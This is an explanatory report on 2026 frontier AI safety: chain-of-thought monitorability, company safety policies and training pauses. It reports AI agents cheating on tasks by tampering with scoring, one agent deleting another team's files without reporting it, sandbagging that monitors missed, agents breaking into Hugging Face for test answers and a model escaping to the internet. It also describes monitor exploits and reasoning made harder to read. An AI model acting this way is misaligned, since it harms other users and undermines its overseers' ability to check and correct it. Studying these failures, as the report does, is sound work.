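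OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because other tests showed it was better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This drop is good evidence of better behaviour only if the monitor still catches the same share of misbehaviour. Mowshowitz pointed out that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good conduct came from reading its reasoning, so lower monitorability weakens that evidence. This objection applies less to results that depend only on Astra's actions.

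### What made the reasoning less informative

Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper, was working at OpenAI when it launched Astra. He attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to direct pressure on the reasoning text or to the architecture. He also reported that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

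Mowshowitz doubted that intelligence was the full explanation. Given Astra's general abilities and the trend across earlier models, he would have expected it to solve five-to-nine-minute maths problems without written reasoning, not 31-minute ones. He suspected that the architecture, the training data or indirect pressure on the reasoning text had contributed. He hoped that OpenAI's explanation was wrong, because a mistake in training is easier to fix than a side effect of intelligence.

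OpenAI had earlier disclosed that it had accidentally let the reward for some models depend on their reasoning text, and concluded that this had probably done little damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found OpenAI's evidence mostly convincing. The reviewer wrote that it removed 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had about releasing those models.

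On 10 November, OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), whose authors include Korbak and Pachocki. It examines the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on data that other models generated. It uses two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it controls what it writes. These are the same abilities that had alarmed people in September.

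| Influence | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Better pretraining | Improves unwritten reasoning |
| Some changes to the architecture | Improve unwritten reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over written reasoning |
| Data generated by models | Can increase control over written reasoning |

The researchers acknowledge that both proxies are imperfect. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can control the text may never use that ability to mislead anyone. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

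The finding on architecture supports the mechanism that Greenblatt and others feared, even if Pachocki is right that it explains little of Astra's decline. The finding on pretraining matters more for the contest between safety and commerce. The study measures pretraining by perplexity, which is the average prediction error from Hoffmann's formula turned into a number of choices:

perplexity = e^L

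The predicted error of 1.99 for DeepMind's Gopher corresponds to a perplexity of 7.3, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 7.3 equally likely tokens. Chinchilla's predicted error of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.0. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) provides further evidence that lower perplexity is associated with stronger unwritten reasoning.

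Lowering perplexity has been the main way companies have improved their models since GPT-3, so they can't give it up as easily as looped layers, which only add some efficiency. If models become harder to monitor as perplexity falls, a norm against neuralese would slow the loss of monitorability but not stop it.

The loss may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the answer. If a model gives safe and unsafe answers equally often, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets the reader predict correctly which kind the model will give 90% of the time, 0.47 bits remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

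This method avoids training the model against a monitor, since that could teach the model to fool the monitor. It improved monitorability in all three test models, whose reasoning had become less readable in different ways. But those models had known faults that the researchers could try to undo, while the decline in Astra seems to come partly from a general improvement in ability. It is not yet known whether the method would work on a model like Astra, or whether it would make the model slower or less capable.

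### Whether OpenAI crossed a line

Adler's "red line" was a norm among researchers that companies had not agreed to follow. The position paper recommended that companies consider how their decisions would affect monitorability, and OpenAI evidently did so. By that standard, OpenAI broke no promise by using a little recurrent depth. But if a company can comply by considering the loss and then accepting it, the recommendation does very little to protect monitorability when a better model is ready to sell.

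The request for measurement and disclosure was much more successful. OpenAI devoted a chapter of the system card to monitorability, let UK AISI publish unflattering results in it, and reported its own failures in detail. This information was embarrassing during a major launch, and The Stack ran the headline *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

The position paper may not deserve all the credit. OpenAI was already protecting the reasoning text in 2024, and Pachocki helped write the paper, so it partly described what his company was inclined to do anyway. The law is another explanation. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice turns the paper's request into a report that developers file with a regulator. Still, the paper gave researchers at several companies a common term and a list of things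 to measure. Without it, critics might have had no agreed standard to hold OpenAI to.

Preservation is harder to judge because the best evidence is not public. If OpenAI's researchers are right that the company limited recurrent depth to keep Astra's reasoning readable, it gave up some efficiency for safety, though no law required it to. Safety concerns would then have influenced the design of a leading product. But outsiders don't know how many loops OpenAI considered, how much performance it gave up, or whether engineering difficulties would have limited the depth anyway. xuan thought models with very many loops would be hard to train.

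OpenAI also now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power. In August, it had paused some training for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring. The Hugging Face break-in had just shown what unmonitored agents could do, so it probably did more than the 2025 paper to lead OpenAI to spend this much on monitoring.

In the system card, OpenAI promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate that a model is aligned. As Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* observed, the company did not define the limit. Publishing the limit would give the promise some force, because anyone could then see whether the next model had crossed it.

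### Watching actions and looking inside

Other kinds of monitoring can replace readable reasoning for some purposes, so losing it would matter less in those cases. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems during coding work, a sensitive monitor with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's day-to-day monitoring system was less reliable, and sometimes failed to give a successful sabotage the top priority that alerts the company's security team.

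It is hard to tell from a model's actions that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's everyday monitor, which sees both reasoning and actions, caught almost none of the wrong answers that Astra and Sol deliberately gave to questions about dangerous knowledge. The company concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance by Astra. Safety frameworks depend on such tests, so the weakness affects them too.

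OpenAI is also working on monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that such monitors would outperform chain-of-thought monitoring within a year. Greenblatt replied that they might do so only because the chain of thought had lost its value. Neel Nanda, who works on reading models' internal activity at Google DeepMind, called the chain of thought the best current tool and said that losing it would be a major tragedy.

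Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that the industry should never have relied on something as fragile as readable reasoning, and that strategies based on preserving it were bound to fail eventually. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this is no reason to break a useful tool before there is a long-term replacement. Achiam has a good case against making readable reasoning the main safeguard, which Pachocki says it has been for OpenAI. But while his argument supports investing in alternatives, it doesn't justify accepting the loss of readable reasoning sooner.

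### What competitors do and disclose

Nobody can say with confidence whether Astra is harder to monitor than its competitors. The system card includes a UK AISI chart of how well models do maths without writing out their reasoning, but the chart has no Claude or Gemini models. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's Claude models had long scored well above OpenAI's on the ability to control their written reasoning, and that Astra had caught up with them. He suggested that Claude's high scores might result from accidental training on reasoning text, which Anthropic had disclosed in a risk report. If so, a company can make its models somewhat harder to monitor without intending to or changing their architecture.

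Evidence of the decline also comes from outside OpenAI. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the frontier models that UK AISI tests before release, some faster than the institute expected.

Many of the people who argued in September wanted companies to agree on a shared limit. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to help set an industry-wide standard, and Korbak hoped that frontier developers would jointly commit never to train a fully recurrent model at the largest scale. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest why this is difficult. In them, restraint holds when each firm can quickly see what the other is doing, but AI companies keep their architectures secret. An inaccurate rumour that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning could have led competitors to abandon it too.

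Publishing the architectures would help competitors copy them. Achiam objected to the press coverage for this reason, arguing that disclosing technical methods speeds up the spread of advanced AI. Dean Ball proposed that independent experts inspect companies' designs and report to the government and the public, as auditors do with financial statements. The experts could then check whether companies comply with a limit without publishing the designs.

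OpenAI has since disclosed a different commercial secret, its internal perplexity measurements. Pachocki (2026) published them on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic has released perplexity figures too. draganover wants every frontier developer to also publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks they can do without writing anything down.

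## Anthropic's attempt to lead the market on safety

When OpenAI published its perplexity figures in November 2026, it hoped competitors would do the same. Anthropic has built its whole strategy on a similar hope. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. They meant to build frontier models carefully, and to be successful enough that other companies would have to be careful too.

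### How the race is supposed to work

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls its attempt to lead the market on safety the "race to the top". The idea, he explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is to show that a responsible practice is possible and let market-like forces push competitors into adopting it. He does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's most detailed example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes safety methods, which competitors can copy, and analyses of risk, which help outsiders oversee the industry.

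In the worked example of a race, the two firms stopped taking risks once safety attracted customers at half the rate that speed did. Amodei is in effect betting that recruits, customers and the press can raise the reward for safety to that level.

Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over its competitors but also speeds up the field by being ahead. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. This weakens the case for staying in front, which is then worthwhile only if the extra influence outweighs the extra speed. Amodei believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but he does not estimate the size of either effect.

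Anthropic attracts staff from its competitors. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意* (2026), 44 people had moved there from OpenAI and only nine had gone the other way. Some of them presumably came for the safety culture, but Anthropic's shares were also rising sharply in value. It is harder to show that the companies these people reject then change their practices, since the evidence is Amodei's account of private conversations. Competitors have visibly copied some of Anthropic's published methods, such as training a model on written principles, but those methods also improved the product. Safety frameworks are a better test of Anthropic's influence because they could have stopped a company from launching a model.

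### A promise to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required safeguards for each. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

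The first version also required Anthropic to test its models each time their effective computing power (adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and to leave a sixfold margin below each threshold. Because the margin was wider than the gap between tests, Anthropic should have had warning before a model became dangerous.

Five weeks later, OpenAI announced that it was working on a similar policy, and it published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in May 2024. The table compares the conditions under which each company said it would hold back and those under which it would loosen its restrictions.

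| Developer | What would hold the company back | What happens if a competitor does less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | No scaling past a level without its safeguards | Could loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency; since October 2024, might lower the safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2023 | No release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high", after mitigations | Since April 2025, may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
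| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Recommended safeguards at each threshold | Since February 2025, adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar rules |

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's copies of Anthropic's policy kept the thresholds and tests, which take relatively few resources. OpenAI's first version also kept a condition for stopping, though Google DeepMind's wording was softer. Anthropic later added an escape clause about careless competitors, and the other two companies added their own within six months. OpenAI's clause required it to confirm that the danger had really changed, admit publicly that it was relaxing its rules, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

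Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight. Governments were also pushing for such frameworks. Britain asked companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul the next May to publish frameworks. METR, then called ARC Evals, had also been working on the idea. Anthropic probably led companies to adopt frameworks sooner and gave them a template, but pressure from recruits and customers alone would probably not have made the frameworks an industry standard.

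Anthropic's policy changed the company's own practices. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards, including classifiers that block questions about chemical and biological weapons. It says the policy led it to develop these classifiers, and some other companies have since built similar ones. But eight days before switching on the safeguards, Anthropic had reduced the types of thieves its security had to stop.

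| Version | What Anthropic relaxed |
| --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced some fixed testing rules, including the sixfold margin, with general ones, and moved routine tests from every three months to every six |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests by the time it built models at the current level |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its third level of security must stop |
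| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to hold back whatever its competitors did |

Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are persuasive. For instance, testing every three months had left staff too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic also added new thresholds, including one for models that speed up AI research. The central promise remained in place until February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

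### The promise rewritten

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The main reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. The company also said its models had come so close to some thresholds that nobody could tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, and the slower laboratory trials ended only after more powerful models had come out. Governments had also done less than Anthropic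 hoped. The highest levels might be impossible for one company to reach, because the RAND Corporation had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently achievable.

Anthropic retained some of its promises to delay, but made them conditional on what competitors do. The promises cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

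| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument | Match their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

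The first promise lapses when Anthropic loses its lead, which is when waiting would start to put it behind its competitors. The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless company releases Anthropic from it. If each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of qualifying, the chance that all four would qualify is only 41%.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that competitive pressure led to the change (Voss, 2026, *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*). Chris Painter of METR told the magazine that he welcomed the new reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, by the former Anthropic researcher Shaya Zarkesh (2026), lists the lost commitment among the safety policies that gave way to competition.

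Anthropic's best defence is that it admitted it might not stop, when it could have kept the promise on paper and defined the higher levels so loosely that it always complied. It also committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. When Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the danger from other companies' models, its board and its independent trust must both approve the report.

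The argument about careless competitors is weaker. In Gan's model, restraint by a single lab still reduces the risk. However, Gan treats all labs as equally careful, while Anthropic's argument depends on its being more careful than the rest, which any company can believe about itself. According to Fortune (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

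Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful company stopped while others continued, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise before ever having to pause. It kept the third-level safeguards, which it had built at what it called reasonable cost. Anthropic had made the commitment out of concern for safety, without any law requiring it, and the expectation of commercial loss was enough to make it drop the commitment. By July 2026 it had revised the policy four more times.

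### Whether customers pay for safety

A company would not need to promise so much if buyers preferred safer models. Anthropic has won business. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that its share of business spending on access to language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Businesses now provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Huxiu.

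Surveys give some support to the idea that safety helped. In Menlo's 2024 survey, businesses that switched models named security and safety (46%) slightly more often than price (44%) or performance (42%). But a bank that chose "security and safety" was probably thinking of leaked customer data, and a model that protects customer data well can still help someone make a weapon. A year later, Menlo found that buyers mostly moved to whichever model performed best. Google's share also rose from 7% to 21% between 2023 and 2025, though Google had no comparable reputation for caution.

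Comparisons between developers do not put Anthropic far ahead. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, a panel of experts gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got a D or a D−. The panel judged policies and disclosures as well as the models, so a company could improve its grade partly by publishing more.

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures behaviour directly. One of its 17 benchmarks counts how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked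 to free up space in shared file storage, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
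| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates, and an OpenAI model has the lowest. Anthropic did better than OpenAI in an earlier British test. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 9.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Each model had 475 runs, and if the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. AISI used hacking tasks with strict limits, so the order may have changed because of the type of task as well as the newer models. AISI also found that the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them about it can't replace testing them.

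If OpenAI improved and overtook Anthropic because Anthropic set an example, the race to the top worked as intended. OpenAI also had its own reason to improve, because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test.

These scores don't correspond closely to sales. GPT-6.2 Astra cheats least, yet people inside OpenAI partly blamed the reception of GPT-6.2 for the company's flat autumn. Anthropic earns more than OpenAI, although its best models cheat about five times as often as Astra. Buyers could not have consulted Gray Swan's scores before December, but they would have noticed if an agent deleted a colleague's files.

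Even a strong correlation between safety and sales would not show that safety increases sales. Good post-training can make an agent both more useful and less likely to cheat, and the buyer may be paying only for the usefulness. Menlo estimated that Anthropic had more than half of the market for coding models in 2025, so many of its customers may have come for better code. Sales can also improve safety, since a company with more revenue can hire more testers. And a company that sells to banks and hospitals will face demands for controls that the maker of a consumer chatbot would not.

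Better evidence comes from cases where Anthropic's reputation or rules changed while the model stayed the same. In February 2026 the company insisted that the Pentagon promise in writing not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused. As news of the dispute spread, Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's US App Store. Consumers seem to have rewarded Anthropic's stand, at least for a while, though free downloads don't necessarily lead to subscriptions, and consumers bring in only a small part of the company's revenue.

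Business customers pushed back when a precaution affected them directly. Anthropic had decided to end "zero data retention", under which it does not keep a customer's prompts and answers. Stored conversations can help a company investigate misuse, but many businesses want theirs deleted. Anthropic reversed the decision, and Zarkesh attributes the reversal to competitive pressure. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biology filters are, and that competitors sometimes use the filters as a selling point against Claude (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

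So customers reward some kinds of safety. They like a company with principles and an agent that does its job properly, but they have little patience for safeguards that get in the way of their own work, even if those safeguards protect other people.

### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei's remark about biologists came from a list of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. He published the list on 21 October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and admitted that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's criticism better. One decision was to hold back the company's Mythos models from February to June, which Amodei said had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Some of Anthropic's other sacrifices are easier to check than this one.

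| Decision | Evidence of a cost | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held back the first Claude in 2022 | ChatGPT reached the public first | A young research company may not have been ready for a mass product |
| Barred Chinese-controlled companies in 2025 | An executive told the Financial Times it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales | It makes Claude harder for Chinese competitors to copy |
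| Refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026 | A $200 million contract and a government blacklisting | The stand pleased staff and the public |
| Strict filters on biology | Amodei's account of competitors' sales pitches | Anthropic could be blamed for an attack that used Claude |

The contract was worth only about 2% of the $9 billion a year that Anthropic was bringing in at the end of 2025. The blacklisting could have cost much more by driving away companies that work for the government. A federal judge ruled it unlawful in August 2026, but Voss notes that a second case was still pending. Anthropic held to its terms before it knew how the courts would rule, which is good evidence that it will accept a serious commercial risk. But the terms came from ethical limits on how governments use AI and had little basis in research findings about language models.

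The 2022 decision fits the theory better, but its outcome is discouraging. According to Time, Anthropic had finished training the first version of Claude that summer and withheld it to do more safety testing and to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic gave up what may have been the most valuable launch in the industry's history, and few people outside the company knew about the decision, so few could follow its example.

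### The objection from a former employee

Zarkesh thinks the theory itself is the problem. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He published his letter to former colleagues about three months after leaving and updated it on 1 December 2026.

He believes the founders were sincere. But if employees think their company is more likely than others to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can more easily justify compromises that do so. In his account, Anthropic first doubted whether it should work on capabilities at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Thompson (2026), a business analyst, reached a similar view in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, arguing that Anthropic's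 belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively.

Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic has an incentive to keep distrusting its competitors, because it justifies its speed by distrusting whoever would otherwise lead. "The more charitable Anthropic becomes in its view of its competitors," he writes, the harder its own acceleration is to defend. He thinks this distrust, of China as well as OpenAI, has got in the way of an agreement to slow down. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, reports that Zarkesh wants Amodei and Sam Altman to talk directly, and that Anthropic declined to comment.

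The evidence for his claims is uneven. The published policies confirm that the commitment to pause was dropped. His claim that Anthropic helped Chinese developers by giving them a strong model to copy also has some support, since Anthropic said in February 2026 that three of them had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. But any leading model would attract copying. Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, and in late 2025 it was Google's progress that prompted OpenAI's "code red".

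Recent events are mixed evidence on distrust. Zarkesh calls OpenAI's release of its perplexity figures "a true olive branch", but concedes that a limit based on perplexity might suit OpenAI commercially. Anthropic has since released its own figures, which is more cooperation than his theory would predict. In September, Altman had agreed within hours when Amodei called for companies to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support. However, publicly agreeing with a competitor is easy, and none of them had yet accepted a shared limit.

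Zarkesh also praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work with outside evaluators, its transfer of many capabilities researchers to safety, and its decision to delay training its next large model. But he objects that the company required very strong reasons for any decision that might let it fall behind. He and Amodei could both be right about the individual decisions and still disagree about their overall effect, because they can see the benefit of each precaution but not the harm from a faster race.

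### A public company

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November brought the strategy to a new audience of public investors. Private investors had already lost patience with Amodei at times. One described him as more like a religious leader than a chief executive, according to a report by The Information translated in ifeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). When a director suggested an advertising campaign about the benefits of AI, Amodei refused because he thought the stakes were existential.

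More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Former employees said the company, which now has more than 5,000 staff, had sometimes struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision and still wanted companies to compete on safety.

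People familiar with Anthropic have argued that going public supports its mission, because a public company must disclose more and submit to closer supervision. OpenAI cited safety as a reason not to go public. According to Huxiu, Altman said that a 2026 listing would be unwise while work on safety and alignment was unfinished. OpenAI's heavy losses would also have looked bad in a prospectus.

The founders still control most votes, so they can resist shareholders for now. Their own wealth is a weaker safeguard. Amodei has pledged to give away 80% of his, but the listing documents call the pledge "voluntary, revocable" (Dina, 2026, *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*). The company also lets him vote the shares he has sent to two charity funds, so he can donate shares without losing control. Thousands of employees hold shares too, so their pay now rises and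 falls daily with the market.

Within nine days of the listing, Anthropic's value had slipped from its first-day level towards $1 trillion. Two days later the company announced the training delay that Zarkesh praised. Investors had not forced it to hurry, at least in the first two weeks after the listing, but they can accept a delay of weeks much more easily than the open-ended pause the company promised in 2023.

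## Restricted releases and training pauses in 2026

Anthropic's six-week delay was one of at least six times in 2026 that Anthropic or OpenAI held back a model or stopped work on one when no law required it. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, but its researchers can still use it. A training pause slows the researchers while sales continue.

| Company and date | What stopped | How long | What prompted it |
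| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February | Public access to its Mythos models | Until June | An evaluation of hacking ability |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | An incident and an evaluation |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October | An incident |
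| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | A finding that the filters were too weak |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Its own choice |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model, as an experiment | Its own choice |

### Claude Mythos and tiered access

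In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, so an outside check was useful. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. That makes the restriction easier to defend, since someone repairing software mostly needs to know where the flaws are, while an attacker also needs a way to exploit them.

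On the earlier trend, other models would have reached the same level around November, but Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, on 9 June. Its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. By November Anthropic was selling one underlying model under two names, an arrangement called tiered access. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

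By Amodei's account, Anthropic lost a good part of its lead by keeping Mythos from everyone. Tiered access does much less commercial harm, because most customers never ask for an exploit or a virus. The evaluation therefore led to a commercially damaging delay of about four months, which Anthropic ended once it had a less damaging safeguard.

That safeguard depends on the filters. Later in June the Trump administration had Anthropic take Fable offline over a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. On the seventh day, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that the government would let Fable return once Anthropic fixed the problem. He thought a complete fix was impossible, because writing secure code requires knowledge of what makes code insecure, and a filter cannot cleanly separate the two. The same month, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval customer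 by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

After June, a developer that held back a model might also have been avoiding a dispute with the US government, so its restraint is slightly weaker evidence that safety research persuaded developers.

### Two halts at OpenAI

OpenAI's first halt followed the Hugging Face break-in of July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely resume.

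On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have reached its safety framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run and a significant amount of other research were still on hold.

OpenAI gives both the break-in and the evaluation as reasons for slowing down. The halt in the research clusters came before 7 August, so the break-in was enough to cause it. The evaluation led to a further rule that OpenAI must monitor Astra whenever it uses tools, not just during training and tests. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the break-in and the evaluation each contributed to the two-week pause.

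OpenAI said the measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* relays an assurance that OpenAI would not pass this cost directly to customers, and predicts longer waits for new products. But Astra went on sale on 3 September, only 27 days after the worrying evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework. A model was approaching the framework's upper limit at the time.

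The second halt came after a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it repaired the flaws they found. Training resumed with no internet access.

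OpenAI also built a central system, described in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. People may take much longer to give the order. Under the August rules, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work.

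During the September halt, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. A safety case is an evidence-based argument about a system's risks, already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Safety researchers had recommended safety cases for years, but OpenAI moved towards them after two incidents in three months.

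METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and, according to Reuters, found an exploit that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unchecked. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Because the review covered the system as it stood on 21 July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, it is impossible to tell whether the findings alone would have led OpenAI to stop anything.

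### Anthropic's choice in November

Anthropic announced several measures on 30 November, and some news reports confused them. It delayed pretraining by six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes this as a delay to a public release. The hold on general releases is separate and has no end date. Anthropic had found that its misuse filters were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

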